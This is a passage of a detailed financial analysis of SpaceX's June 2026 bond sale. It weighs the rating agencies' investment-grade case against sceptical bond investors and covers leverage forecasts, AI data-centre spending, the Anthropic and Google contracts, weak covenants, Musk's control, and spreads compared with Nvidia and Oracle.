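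SpaceX's past spending gives a very rough estimate of what this expansion would cost. From the start of 2023 to March 2026, the AI business spent $26.5 billion on long-lived assets and ended up with about 1.0 gigawatt of computing capacity. That total includes some equipment that was not yet running and leaves out older or leased chips that supplied some of the capacity. At around $26 billion per gigawatt, the next 400 megawatts would cost between $10 billion and $11 billion, which the AI business was spending about every four months. The $25 billion of extra spending room from the bonds would buy a little less than one more gigawatt, about as much as SpaceX already had.

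SpaceX also planned to make its own chips. It was developing a factory called Terafab with Tesla, Musk's car company, and the chipmaker Intel. The factory is meant to produce 1 terawatt of computing hardware a year, which is 1,000 times the combined capacity of the two Colossus sites. A $25 billion bond sale could not pay for a project of that size.

### What SpaceX planned to build in orbit

SpaceX attributed the recent growth in AI capital expenditure to data centres on Earth. It also planned data centres in space, but did not expect to launch the first satellites for AI computing before 2028. The satellites depended on Starship, which had made 12 test flights by June 2026 and was due to start carrying payloads to orbit in the second half of the year. SpaceX had invested more than $15 billion in the rocket.

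SpaceX wanted to launch 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year "over time". Running continuously for a year, that capacity would use a fifth as much electricity as the United States generated in 2025. If it cost roughly as much per gigawatt as SpaceX's capacity on the ground, each year's capacity would cost about $2.6 trillion, more than the company was worth at the June share price.

SpaceX argues that computing in space will be cheaper because satellites can run on sunlight and do not need a grid connection. But most of the cost on Earth is in the computers. At the end of 2025, SpaceX's servers and networking equipment had cost more than seven times as much as its data-centre infrastructure. The orbital plan therefore needs much cheaper chips as well as cheap launches, which may be why SpaceX wants Terafab.

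Musk's pay depends partly on a still larger target. In March 2026 SpaceX granted him 302 million restricted shares that he can keep only if the company reaches certain market values and completes data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. SpaceX classed meeting these conditions as improbable in its accounts and recorded no cost for the shares. The accounting test is strict, but the classification suggests that lenders should not treat the more distant targets as a spending forecast.

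### How much of the spending SpaceX could still cancel

SpaceX had signed binding contracts for only a small part of this spending. At the end of 2025 it had $25.5 billion of commitments that it could not cancel. About $19.6 billion of this was for radio frequencies it was buying from the satellite company EchoStar, and it planned to pay for more than half of those in shares. The other roughly $6 billion was mainly for AI infrastructure, rented cloud computing and other services. That excludes the turbines and chip leases, but AI capital expenditure was running at $31 billion a year.

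SpaceX told investors that it might cut spending on data centres if it needed fewer of them or needed them later, and that it aimed to keep an investment-grade rating. The terms of the bonds left the decision to cut with SpaceX. A cut would save cash quickly, since the AI business was responsible for nearly all of the cash burn. But SpaceX would still owe the debt on chips it had already bought or leased, and a cut would conflict with its plan to build as fast as power and equipment allowed.

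## The case for lending: the rating agencies and the buyers

SpaceX could slow its building programme, which was one of the main reasons the three big rating agencies considered it a fairly safe borrower. They published their ratings on 18 June 2026, six days after the shares began trading. Moody's gave Baa1, Fitch gave the equivalent BBB+, and S&P gave BBB, one step lower. All three added a stable outlook, meaning they did not expect to change the rating soon.

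These were high grades for a company that had burned $14 billion the year before. Starbucks and the home-improvement chain Lowe's had the same grade from Moody's, while Tesla was two notches lower, according to Herald Business' *Moody's assigns Baa1, S&P gives BBB*. Moody's also gave Nvidia a Baa1 when it first rated the company almost a decade ago, but by then Nvidia had been public for 16 years and had free cash flow of more than $1 billion, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

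### How a loss-making company can be investment grade

A rating agency assesses whether a company will pay its lenders on time, which depends only partly on profit. Depreciation adds to SpaceX's loss without using up cash that could pay interest, and a profitable company can default if a large loan falls due when it is short of cash.

SpaceX owed $38.4 billion at the end of June, including its chip leases, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series on the company's filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The company had about $100 billion in cash, enough to repay all its lenders more than twice.

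It was harder to judge what would happen once SpaceX had spent that cash, so the agencies forecast its leverage, which is debt divided by yearly EBITDA. Fitch counts all of a company's debt, while S&P first subtracts its cash. Based on SpaceX's debt at the end of June and its adjusted EBITDA for 2025, its leverage was 5.8 by Fitch's method and zero by S&P's.

### What each agency relied on

Moody's rated SpaceX using its method for telecommunications companies, because Starlink brings in most of the revenue and earnings. It called Starlink the company's main source of cash and praised SpaceX's "exceptional franchise strength" in rocket launches and satellite internet (Mealha, 2026, *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high*). Moody's expected strong growth in revenue and earnings through 2028, mostly from Starlink. It also expected the AI business to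 reach a turning point, and cited contracts to rent computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, worth a combined $75 billion. SpaceX's importance to NASA and the US military also counted in its favour (Now Finance, *SpaceX獲標普穆迪惠譽投資級評級*).

Fitch put more weight on SpaceX's rocket business. SpaceX had carried more than 80% of all mass launched to orbit since 2023, and Fitch thought rivals had almost no chance of breaking into commercial launch during its forecast period. It also treated Starlink and the rental of AI computing as fast-growing sources of recurring revenue (GMT8 Press' *SpaceX receives an investment-grade rating of BBB+ from Fitch Ratings* (2026)).

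S&P saw a "solid foundation" in launches and Starlink, but weighed this against the AI business's weak competitive position and SpaceX's huge need for capital. It forecast that SpaceX would burn more cash in 2027 and still more in 2028, when its debt net of cash would reach $132 billion. Reports differ by a year on when the burn would end. Bloomberg's article in Advisor Perspectives says SpaceX would be cash-flow negative "until 2030", and Cape Fear Advisors gives 2029 as the last such year, but Treasury & Risk says the burn would continue through 2030.

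S&P and Fitch both forecast SpaceX's leverage. S&P's forecast comes from Eastmoney's *标普授予SpaceX“BBB”信用评级* (2026), and most of the other details below come from Cape Fear Advisors.

| | S&P (BBB) | Fitch (BBB+) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt counted | After subtracting cash | All debt |
| Forecast leverage | Peak of 1.2 in 2028; below 2.0 until 2029 | About 1.7 in 2026 and 1.9 in 2027 |
| Warning level | Rating assumes less than 2.0; SpaceX is committed to issuing shares if leverage nears 3 | Downgrade possible if leverage stays above 2.5 |
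| Condition for an upgrade | | Among others, willingness to cut investment to protect its credit |

SpaceX's leverage target was between 2 and 3. If Fitch and SpaceX measure leverage the same way, the company could meet that target and still lose its BBB+ rating, falling to BBB if Fitch cut it by one notch.

### Why S&P went one notch lower

S&P's lower grade probably came from its view of the AI business and had little to do with the amount of debt. S&P expected leverage to peak at only 1.2, and its forecasts would have looked comfortable for an established business. Fitch counted computing contracts as recurring revenue, and Moody's used a method designed for companies with monthly subscribers. S&P gave more weight to the chance that the AI business would fall behind its competitors.

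Nine days before the ratings came out, Woodruff and Hebert (2026), analysts at the bond research firm CreditSights, warned in *SpaceX IPO and Ratings in Focus* that differences in the agencies' methods could affect how they assessed SpaceX. The agencies disagreed by only one notch, and none of them rated the company as junk.

### How much growth the forecasts needed

S&P's two forecasts for 2028 allow a rough check. If the $132 billion of debt and the leverage of 1.2 use the same definition of debt, SpaceX's EBITDA that year would be:

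132 / 1.2 = $110 billion

That is almost 17 times the $6.6 billion of EBITDA SpaceX reported for 2025. With the same debt, EBITDA of $44 billion would put leverage at 3, the level at which SpaceX was committed to issuing shares. Its EBITDA could therefore grow almost sevenfold and still leave it at that level.

The forecast of $110 billion in EBITDA is less extreme relative to the investment behind it. In August, S&P expected SpaceX to spend $495 billion on long-lived assets between 2026 and 2028. The forecast would be a yearly return of about 22% on that sum, before depreciation. This is possible if customers rent the new capacity at good prices, which S&P had to assume.

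Fitch's 2027 forecast of 1.9 times leverage required much less EBITDA, about $20 billion if debt stayed at $38.4 billion. The computing contracts could provide a large part of that. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, and Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026, for a total of $26 billion a year before SpaceX's costs.

But SpaceX would receive the $75 billion that Moody's cited only if both contracts run until the middle of 2029. Either side can end the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months. The Google contract has a similar 90-day clause that applies from the end of 2026. SpaceX could therefore be sure of only about six months of payments from each, or at most $13 billion in total.

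Customers short of computing capacity have good reason to stay, and if they left, SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else or use them for Grok. But a general fall in demand for AI would give Anthropic and Google a reason to leave just when other customers were scarce. The contracts show that large companies would pay for SpaceX's computing capacity in 2026. They are weaker evidence that companies would still pay in 2028, when S&P expected debt to peak relative to earnings.

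### What Starlink and the rockets could support

Starlink was the part of the case that depended least on forecasts. In 2025 it earned 63 cents of adjusted EBITDA per dollar of revenue, and PitchBook (2026), a financial-data company, attributed nearly all of SpaceX's free cash flow to it. Its subscribers rose from 10.3 million at the end of March to 12 million in early June. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year if Anthropic left, but very little if any one Starlink subscriber did.

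In 2025 the Connectivity business earned almost five times the $1.46 billion of yearly interest on the new bonds. After paying for its own satellites and equipment, it had $3.0 billion left. That would cover the interest twice, but not the interest plus the three chip leases, which will probably cost well over $3 billion a year.

The rocket business itself contributed little cash, with adjusted EBITDA of $653 million in 2025. It mattered to lenders mostly because it gave Starlink cheap launches. Much of the mass SpaceX carries to orbit consists of Starlink satellites, so the 80% figure reflects Starlink's growth as well as demand from outside customers.

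The government's need for SpaceX also gives bondholders only limited protection. If SpaceX ran out of money, NASA and the US military would want its rockets to keep flying, but they could get that without rescuing bondholders, because American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court reduces its debts.

Moody's also warned that technical trouble or delays with the new version of Starship could hurt SpaceX's growth. Starship matters to lenders even if they ignore Mars, because SpaceX needs it for its next generation of Starlink satellites. According to GMT8 Press (2026), S&P left the more distant projects out of its rating, including trips to the Moon and Mars, data centres in orbit and a large chip factory in Texas. S&P could not yet quantify most of them but noted that they might need long-term financing. SpaceX's debt could therefore rise well above $132 billion if Musk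 pursued them with borrowed money.

### How much spending SpaceX could really cut

According to Asianet Newsable, all three agencies regarded the cash burn as a choice to invest in growth rather than a sign that the existing businesses could not cover their own costs. Fitch expected SpaceX to postpone optional projects if it had trouble raising money. The 2025 accounts support the agencies' view of the cash burn.

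In August, S&P considered about half of the $495 billion optional. That leaves almost $250 billion over three years, or some $83 billion a year, four times what SpaceX spent in 2025. Contracts alone cannot explain a total this large, since at the end of 2025 SpaceX had only $25.5 billion of commitments it could not cancel. S&P presumably also counted spending that SpaceX could legally stop but would badly need, such as replacing old satellites and providing the computing capacity it had promised to customers.

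SpaceX could not cover that half from its savings. It had told the agencies that it aimed to hold at least $25 billion in cash, so at the end of June it had about $75 billion available to spend. Even after deep cuts, it would need well over $100 billion more from its operations or from new investors and lenders by the end of 2028. Cape Fear Advisors described the cash reserve as frozen. SpaceX could still spend it in an emergency, but would then lose one of the reasons for its rating.

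A cut would also reduce the earnings that the leverage forecasts relied on. This would matter little if the cut came early. If SpaceX had stopped building in June 2026, it could have repaid its debts from cash and relied on Starlink's earnings. But S&P forecast that the cash would be gone by 2028. At the average rate on the June bonds, $132 billion of debt would cost $7.7 billion a year in interest, slightly more than Connectivity's adjusted EBITDA in 2025. Starlink will probably be larger by 2028, but it would have little left over to repay the principal.

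SpaceX's ability to cut spending therefore protects lenders most while its plans are going well, when it has the least reason to cut. Each new chip lease also reduces that ability, because it replaces spending SpaceX could have stopped with payments it must make for years. In October 2026 SpaceX agreed to lease Nvidia chips for about $40 billion, and Fitch kept SpaceX's rating at BBB+ because its forecast already included the capacity (Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease*).

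### Whether shareholders would pay when lenders needed them to

SpaceX could also sell more shares. Its market value was still around $2 trillion when the bond sale began, so raising even $50 billion would have diluted existing shareholders by only about 2.5%. The shareholders' stake, often called an "equity cushion" because it absorbs losses before lenders do, was more than 50 times the company's debt.

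However, a high market value is useful only if investors will buy new shares near that price, and the events most likely to make SpaceX need the money would also lower the price. SpaceX's market value had already fallen by more than $600 billion over three days before the bonds were priced, without any serious bad news about the business.

Suppose that in 2028 SpaceX has the $132 billion of debt S&P forecast, its AI business and rockets earn nothing, and Connectivity's EBITDA has doubled to $14.3 billion. To bring leverage down to 2 times EBITDA, SpaceX would have to repay about $103 billion. Raising that much by selling shares would take a larger sale than its record IPO in June 2026, and SpaceX would have to attempt it just after its main growth plan had failed.

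Whether investors would buy depends on what SpaceX is worth without AI, and estimates vary widely. PitchBook valued the launch business and Starlink together at about $1.5 trillion, so a $103 billion sale would be a manageable 7% of that value. Snyder, an analyst whose estimates Benzinga reported, valued them at only $347 billion, which would make the same sale equal to 30%.

SpaceX's commitment to issue shares as its leverage neared 3 was supposed to prevent this by making the company act sooner. That would probably work if the AI business grew more slowly than planned. But in a crash, the share price could fall within days, before a quarterly report showed any problem with leverage.

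### The agencies' concern about Musk

Keeping $25 billion in cash, slowing construction and selling shares early are decisions for SpaceX's management, and Musk holds about 82% of the votes. The bridge loan had limited SpaceX's debt, but that limit ended when the company repaid the loan, and investment-grade bonds rarely include such a limit. Bondholders therefore had to trust Musk to protect the rating even when that slowed his plans.

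Moody's said that Musk's control limited independent oversight by the board and left SpaceX heavily dependent on him. Fitch also treated his control as a constraint on the bonds' rating, according to AllMind's *SpaceX receives BBB+ rating from Fitch for notes offering*. Both agencies still rated SpaceX higher than S&P did.

Musk had reasons to keep his word. SpaceX planned to borrow repeatedly, and a downgrade to junk would make every later loan more expensive. The company had no plans to pay dividends or buy back shares, so the cash would at least stay in the business. But Musk also had a large pay award that depended on building data centres in space, and no comparable award for a good credit rating is known.

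### What the buyers saw in it

Investors had placed about $30 billion of orders before the bond sale formally began, which means many already accepted at least part of the agencies' case. John Lloyd, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Janus Henderson, argued that much of SpaceX's near-term spending would "realize returns pretty quickly". The Anthropic and Google contracts support his argument, at least for the first data centres.

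Lloyd also thought the ratings could rise. If Musk achieved three-quarters of his plans, Lloyd said, SpaceX could look more like the "hyperscalers", giant cloud-computing companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. An upgrade would normally raise the price of SpaceX's bonds, so bondholders could benefit from Musk's success in addition to earning interest.

Other possible buyers were more hesitant. Ross Pamphilon of Impax Asset Management was considering the bonds because of Starlink, but described the AI business as a cash burn "bolted onto" Starlink. Investors with this view could limit their risk by choosing the five-year bonds, which drew the strongest demand. But those bonds fall due in 2031, a year or two after S&P expected SpaceX to stop burning cash, so their buyers would still have to hold them through the most expensive years of the building programme or sell them early.

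## The case against lending at that price: the sceptical bond investors

The sceptics mostly objected to the price. They thought 5.35% to 6.65% a year was too little for the risks, though few expected SpaceX to default soon. In *SpaceX: Reading between the lines*, TwentyFour Asset Management, a London bond manager, judged the near-term credit risk low but thought the ratings a little too optimistic. Kondelidou, in *Liontrust’s Kondelidou*, praised Starlink and the rocket business, then explained why the investment firm Liontrust had decided not to buy.

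### Why a valuable company can pay a wide spread

Grant Nachman, the founder of Shorecliff Asset Management, said in an article carried by Treasury & Risk that "the equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't." He argued that bondholders therefore "have to get paid for the risk", even when the borrower is worth trillions.

For example, a hypothetical company sells a share and a one-year bond for $100 each. The bond pays 6%, while a one-year Treasury bond pays 4.5%.

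| Outcome after one year | Chance | Value of the share | Payment on the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | $220 | $106 |
| Middling | 68% | $70 | $106 |
| Bad: the company defaults | 2% | $0 | $40 |
| **Average** | | **$113.60** | **$104.68** |

The bondholder earns 4.68% on average, barely more than a Treasury bond pays, because the rare default uses up nearly all of the spread.

Now suppose the managers choose a bolder plan that doubles the value of the share in the good outcome to $440, but also doubles the chance of default to 4%. The share's average value rises from $113.60 to $178.20, but the bond's average payment falls to $103.36, less than a Treasury bond would pay. To restore the old average, the company would have to pay almost 7.4%, a spread of about 2.9 percentage points instead of 1.5.

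The example exaggerates the risk of default. Companies rated BBB have historically defaulted far less often than once in 50 years, so their spreads usually more than cover the average loss. Lenders want the extra return partly because defaults tend to come when their other investments are also losing money. Julian Howard of the investment firm GAM raised this concern about SpaceX's bonds, according to Quartz (2026). He said nearly all investors already own American technology shares and buy bonds to diversify. If spending on AI collapsed, SpaceX's bonds would probably fall along with those shares.

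The best reply to Nachman is in the middling row, where the shareholder loses 30% and the bondholder loses nothing. As TwentyFour pointed out, technology companies can disappoint their shareholders badly and still pay their lenders in full. A high share price also helps lenders, because the company can sell shares to repay debt. But Subran, Bong-Maurer and Ye, in *The (A)Iceberg Beneath*, warn that technology companies' debts fall due on schedule, while the value of their shares can reverse within a quarter. They still consider default a remote risk.

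Bondholders could also gain a little if SpaceX succeeded, as John Lloyd of Janus Henderson hoped. SpaceX sold its ten-year bonds at a spread of 1.4 percentage points. If an upgrade soon halved that spread, the bonds' price would rise by about 5%. But this gain was not entirely secure, because SpaceX can buy back a whole tranche at 101% of face value if it decides that sales to certain foreign buyers have put its tax credits at risk and gives notice by the end of 2026.

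### Whether to count income that has not arrived

Michael Campion, a portfolio manager at PGIM, objected that investment-grade investors care about whether a company can repay its debts and are used to lending against actual cash flow, not expectations, according to 鲍 in *IPO后又天量发债“惹毛”市场，SpaceX债券直逼“垃圾级”，跌速之快让交易员惊讶*. Ludovic Subran, the chief investment officer at the insurer Allianz, made the same point by joking that shareholders might go to Mars with you, but bondholders just ask where their coupon is.

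Sal Naro of Coherence Credit Strategies made a similar complaint about the rating agencies. He told Bloomberg, in the article carried by Advisor Perspectives, that they were giving SpaceX "a lot of leeway" for events that had not yet happened.

Campion's rule would have allowed SpaceX much less debt. Fitch said it might downgrade the company if debt stayed above 2.5 times yearly EBITDA. SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA was $6.6 billion in 2025, which puts that limit at about $16.5 billion. The company owed $38.4 billion at the end of June. A lender had to count either future earnings or the cash in SpaceX's accounts to justify the other roughly $22 billion.

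SpaceX's cash would have paid the interest on the new bonds for 68 years, but the company had raised that money to spend. In 2025 its capital expenditure was three times the cash from its operations. TwentyFour called this kind of imbalance highly unusual for a company rated BBB+.

SpaceX also gave lenders little help in estimating its future spending. Kondelidou attended its roadshow, the presentations a company gives to possible buyers. She wrote that roadshows normally focus on debt, available cash and other financial measures, but SpaceX's focused on its long-term strategy. TwentyFour noted that the company gave no clear guidance on future capital expenditure. Lenders willing to count future AI income still had to guess how much of it SpaceX would spend.

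By June, however, some of the AI income had begun to arrive. Anthropic was paying at a rate of $15 billion a year for computing capacity, almost five times the AI business's revenue in 2025. Kondelidou thought the Anthropic and Google contracts made SpaceX less dependent on quick success for its Grok chatbot. Campion's argument is therefore weaker against the data centres than against Grok or computing in orbit.

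His rule would also be too strict for lending in general, because lenders regularly finance pipelines and power stations that have not yet earned anything. But those projects usually have long contracts that customers cannot easily cancel, whereas SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google have 90-day exit clauses. Anthropic had also been a customer for less than two months when SpaceX sold the bonds.

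Ross Pamphilon of Impax took a position between Campion's and Lloyd's. According to Outlook Business, he thought SpaceX's credit depended largely on Starlink's growth and on whether the AI business could support itself before the company ran out of available equity. That would not require the AI business to be profitable in 2026. Liontrust's Kondelidou was more cautious, writing that too much of the case still depended on businesses with unproven economics and that the return did not make up for this.

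### Why more borrowing worried the first lenders

Subran also objected to the timing, telling the *Financial Times* that selling $25 billion of bonds so soon after the share sale was a clear sign of markets entering "bubble territory" (Borse, 2026). If he was right, SpaceX had good reason to raise money while investors were generous. Its lenders would be safer if it still had the cash when the bubble burst, but in trouble if it had already spent the money and needed more.

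Mark Dowding, the chief investment officer for fixed income at RBC BlueBay, expected SpaceX to need more debt. He wrote that bondholders had evidently concluded that a loss-making company might issue much more debt before making a profit, as 鲍 reports. Michael Leshock of KeyBanc Capital Markets estimated that SpaceX could burn $28 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, according to Axios. In October SpaceX borrowed another $40 billion in private credit, at rates of up to 8.75% (Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*).

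New debt can hurt existing bondholders long before a default. Investors who expect another large sale have less reason to buy the old bonds, which lowers the price of those bonds. SpaceX was also competing for lenders' money with Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, which, according to Fortune (2026), sold more than $300 billion of bonds between the start of 2025 and July 2026.

The greater danger is that new debt leaves less for each lender if the company fails. If SpaceX collapsed with debts of $38.4 billion and its assets sold for $60 billion, it could repay everyone. If it instead owed the $132 billion that S&P forecast for 2028, and all lenders had equal claims, the same sale would repay each of them 45 cents on the dollar. If $40 billion of that debt were secured on assets worth $40 billion, the secured lenders would recover everything, and the others would share the remaining $20 billion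 and receive 22 cents on the dollar.

### What the bond contract allows

This is why the ranking of the bonds matters. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on the day the sale closed, puts them level with the company's existing and future unsubordinated debt. Later unsecured lenders would therefore rank equally with the June bondholders, and later secured lenders could rank ahead of them.

SpaceX is also the only company that owes the money, because its subsidiaries did not guarantee the bonds. If the xAI subsidiary failed, its own creditors would be paid first from its assets, and only what was left of them would be available to SpaceX's bondholders.

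Lenders can protect themselves with covenants, promises that restrict what a borrower may do. SpaceX's *Indenture* (2026), the contract for the June bonds, contains few.

| If SpaceX wants to... | Restriction in the covenants |
|---|---|
| Take on more unsecured debt | None |
| Pledge satellites or radio frequencies to another lender | None |
| Pledge a major US factory or spaceport | Bondholders must get equal security, with many exceptions |
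| Pay dividends or buy back shares | None |
| Buy another company that has large debts | None |
| Merge into another company | The new company must take over the bonds |

The main protection, the covenant on pledged property, is narrow. It covers American factories, test plants, spaceports, research facilities and several other kinds of building, but only those with a book value of at least 2% of SpaceX's total assets. It excludes the company's main campuses at Starbase in Texas and Hawthorne in California. The board can also exclude any facility it decides in good faith is not important to the business as a whole.

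The list does not include data centres. A lawyer might argue that a data centre used to develop Grok is a research facility, but SpaceX could probably pledge most of its AI computers without giving bondholders any security. It could do the same with Starlink's satellites, so the covenant does little to protect the assets behind SpaceX's most reliable income.

SpaceX can pledge even listed property to lenders who finance its purchase or construction. It can also borrow up to 7.5% of its total assets against listed property for any purpose. If those assets were $200 billion, the limit would be $15 billion. Raising money increases the limit, because the cash counts as an asset until SpaceX spends it.

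Unlike the bridge loan, the bonds do not bar SpaceX from moving Starlink's assets out of the group. The bond contract requires a buyer to take over the bonds only if SpaceX transfers "all or substantially all" of its assets, a phrase the contract does not define. Starlink provides most of SpaceX's revenue but is only one of its businesses, so a sale of Starlink alone could end in a court dispute.

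Bondholders also have few grounds for demanding early repayment. They can do so if SpaceX is 30 days late on an interest payment, fails to repay principal on time, goes bankrupt, or breaks a covenant and does not fix it within 90 days of a formal notice. Missing a payment on another loan is not enough by itself, although a general failure to pay debts may be. A downgrade to junk does not give them that right.

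Anyone who wants to declare a default must also state that they would not profit overall from one. The clause targets investors who own some bonds but have bought more insurance against default through credit default swaps. It protects SpaceX from lenders who want it to fail, and probably ordinary bondholders too.

Weak covenants are normal for investment-grade bonds, so SpaceX's were not unusual. New debt could even make the June bondholders safer, if it funded data centres that earned well over their cost. The company told investors that its target of an investment-grade rating would be a "guardrail" for future spending, but TwentyFour noted that SpaceX could abandon this policy whenever it liked. Lenders often accept loose terms from established companies because they can judge them by decades of steady profits, but SpaceX asked for similar freedom while it was making losses and had a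 very short public record.

### Why Musk's control mattered to lenders

James Dow, a professor at London Business School, argued that SpaceX's long-term debt was much less attractive because the company depended heavily on Elon Musk, had no succession plan and had exceptionally weak governance. Moody's and Fitch had also warned about its dependence on Musk.

Dow's argument is strongest for the 30-year bonds. Musk was 54 when SpaceX sold them and will be 85 when they fall due. Someone else will almost certainly be running the company by then, and buyers could not know who. The covenants do not require SpaceX to buy back the bonds if Musk leaves or sells control. Buyers of the five-year bonds took much less of this risk.

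Deals among Musk's companies were a more immediate concern. When SpaceX bought xAI and took on its debts, Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. SpaceX needed a waiver from its banks for that purchase, but the bond contract would not require the June bondholders' consent if SpaceX bought another of Musk's companies with all its debts.

The chip leases from a SpaceX director's firm and the Terafab factory planned with Tesla raise similar conflicts of interest. These arrangements may be good for SpaceX, but bondholders do not vote, and Musk controls 82% of the votes, so other shareholders have little power to stop a deal that favours one of his other companies.

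SpaceX added an independent director, Roelof Botha, on 16 June, a week before the bond sale (SpaceX (2026)). He can question a deal before it goes ahead, which is some help to lenders, but his appointment does not change who controls the company or provide a successor.

A better reply is that Musk's shares rank behind the bonds, so he would lose a fortune before lenders lost anything. That gives him a strong reason to avoid bankruptcy, but also a reason to prefer the bolder plan in the example above, which made the share much more valuable and the bond worse.

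Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K Investment Management, had a milder concern. "Is it a 'trust me' story? I think it is," he said in the article carried by Treasury & Risk. He expected bondholders to have to put up with "noise" in the headlines even if Musk and the company did well. An insurer that plans to hold a bond until it falls due can ignore a bad week caused by something Musk has said, but a fund whose clients can withdraw their money at any time may have to sell during that week at whatever price it can get.

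## What lenders charged SpaceX, Nvidia and Oracle

SpaceX sold all $25 billion of the bonds on 23 June. The ten-year bonds paid a spread of 1.40 percentage points over Treasury bonds, and the 30-year bonds paid 1.75. The average spread in the BBB tier is roughly 1.0 points, according to Treasury & Risk. Ten-year bonds from Intel, a chipmaker with similar ratings, were trading at a spread about half a point below SpaceX's, according to Quartz.

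Moody's and Fitch had both rated SpaceX at the top of the BBB tier, so lenders who trusted them should have charged it a little less than the BBB average. But new bonds usually pay slightly more than bonds that already trade, because the borrower has to attract a lot of money in one day, so a small part of the gap may have nothing to do with SpaceX.

If lenders' doubts added 0.4 percentage points to the interest rate on all of SpaceX's bonds, they cost the company about $100 million a year. In 2025, the company spent that much on chips, rockets and other long-lived assets every two days. The extra interest therefore matters more as a measure of lenders' doubts than as an expense.

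### Why the peak order figure misleads

The banks first offered a spread of about 1.65 points on the ten-year bonds and then cut it to 1.40, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026). They cut the 30-year spread from roughly 2.0 points to 1.75. Orders peaked at almost $90 billion but had fallen to $73 billion by the time the banks set the final terms. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that a source had told Reuters orders were nearly $85 billion. That figure is probably from a different point in the day.

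The most likely reason orders fell is the cut in the spread, since some investors would have lent at 1.65 points but not at 1.40. Lane (2026) reports in *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* that orders fell most for the 20- and 30-year bonds.

Final orders of $73 billion were 2.9 times the size of the sale, below the average of about four times for investment-grade sales in 2026. Earlier in the day, The Next Web had made demand look above average by comparing peak orders with the smallest likely sale, $20 billion, which gave a ratio of more than four.

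Four times is a demanding standard for such a large sale, though. Most bond sales are far smaller, and a fund can put only a limited amount into one company. SpaceX would have needed $100 billion of final orders to match the average. It also used some of the demand to raise the sale from $20 billion to $25 billion. At the original size, the same final orders would have covered it 3.65 times.

Order totals are also a poor guide to how safe investors think a borrower is. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold $25 billion of bonds eight days before SpaceX and drew roughly $85 billion in orders (Mealha, 2026, *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021*). That was slightly less than SpaceX's peak orders, although Nvidia is a much stronger borrower. Investors compare the spread on offer with the spread they think the company's risk justifies, so a risky bond can attract more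 orders than a safe one if its spread is generous enough.

Strong demand for a bond sale does not protect the buyers from later losses either. In September 2025 Oracle, an American database and cloud-computing company, received $90 billion of orders for an $18 billion sale. By early February the spreads on those bonds had widened by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026). A change of that size lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 5%.

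### Why lenders preferred the shortest bonds

Demand was strongest for SpaceX's five-year bonds. Connect CRE, a property-news site, puts their spread at about 1.06 points before it began to widen, and their coupon suggests that SpaceX sold them at about 1.1. The ten-year bonds paid 0.3 points more a year and the 30-year bonds about 0.65 more, but many lenders decided that this was not enough to justify lending for longer.

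Investors who preferred the shorter bonds may have feared a default in the more distant future, when Musk might no longer be in charge. Anyone who might have to sell before the bonds fell due would also have wanted the shorter ones, even if they never expected a default. Investors had good reason to expect SpaceX to borrow again soon, which could push its yields up, and a rise in yields would lower the price of the shorter bonds by less.

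Nvidia's sale included bonds of the same lengths, so the two companies' spreads can be compared directly. Nvidia's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2026) gives spreads of 0.35 points at five years, 0.50 at ten and 0.65 at 30. SpaceX's spread was about 0.75 points higher than Nvidia's at five years and 1.10 points higher at 30, but it was roughly three times Nvidia's at all three lengths. That looks more like ordinary caution about a riskier borrower than a particular concern about whether SpaceX could repay its debt in 2056.

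SpaceX still sold $6.0 billion of 20- and 30-year bonds, almost as much as the $6.5 billion Nvidia sold. Lenders preferred to be repaid early, but they were willing to wait if they were paid a higher interest rate.

### The three borrowers side by side

SpaceX, Nvidia and Oracle each sold $25 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars and spreads in percentage points.

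| | SpaceX | Nvidia | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in June 2026 (Moody's / S&P) | Baa1 / BBB | Aa1 / AA | Baa2 / BBB |
| Period covered by the next four rows | 2025 | Three months to 26 April 2026 | Year to 31 May 2026 |
| Net profit or loss | −4.9 | 58.3 | 17.0 |
| Cash from operations | 6.8 | 50.3 | 32.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 20.7 | 1.8 | 55.7 |
| Free cash flow | −14.0 | 48.6 | −23.7 |
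| Debt | 38.4 after its sale | 8.5 before its sale | 129.5 |
| Latest bond sale | 25 in June | 25 in June | 25 in February |
| Peak orders | about 89 | about 85 | about 129 |
| Five-year spread | about 1.1 | 0.35 | 1.56 (default insurance, June) |
| Ten-year spread at sale | 1.40 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 30-year spread | 1.75 | 0.65 | 2.09 (bond due 2052, June) |

Oracle's five- and 30-year figures come from trading on 11 June, reported in *Oracle Bonds Rally as It Signals Disciplined Funding Outlook* (Mutua, 2026). The five-year figure is the yearly price of a credit default swap, which insures a lender against Oracle's default and usually costs about as much as the spread on a bond of the same length.

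Nvidia's column covers only three months, so it understates the company's lead. At the rate Nvidia (2026) brought in cash during that time, it could have repaid all $25 billion of its new borrowing in about seven weeks. Its profit included $15.9 billion of gains on shares it held in other companies, which reflect stock prices more than chip sales, but its free cash flow did not depend on those gains.

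Nvidia had little need to borrow. It spent less than 4% of its cash from operations on long-lived assets, because other companies manufacture its chips. It had also returned about $20 billion to shareholders during the quarter and put $18.6 billion into investments not traded on a stock exchange. It said it was selling the bonds for general corporate purposes and to repay older notes. If Nvidia struggled to pay its lenders, it could stop buying back shares long before it had to cut anything its business needed.

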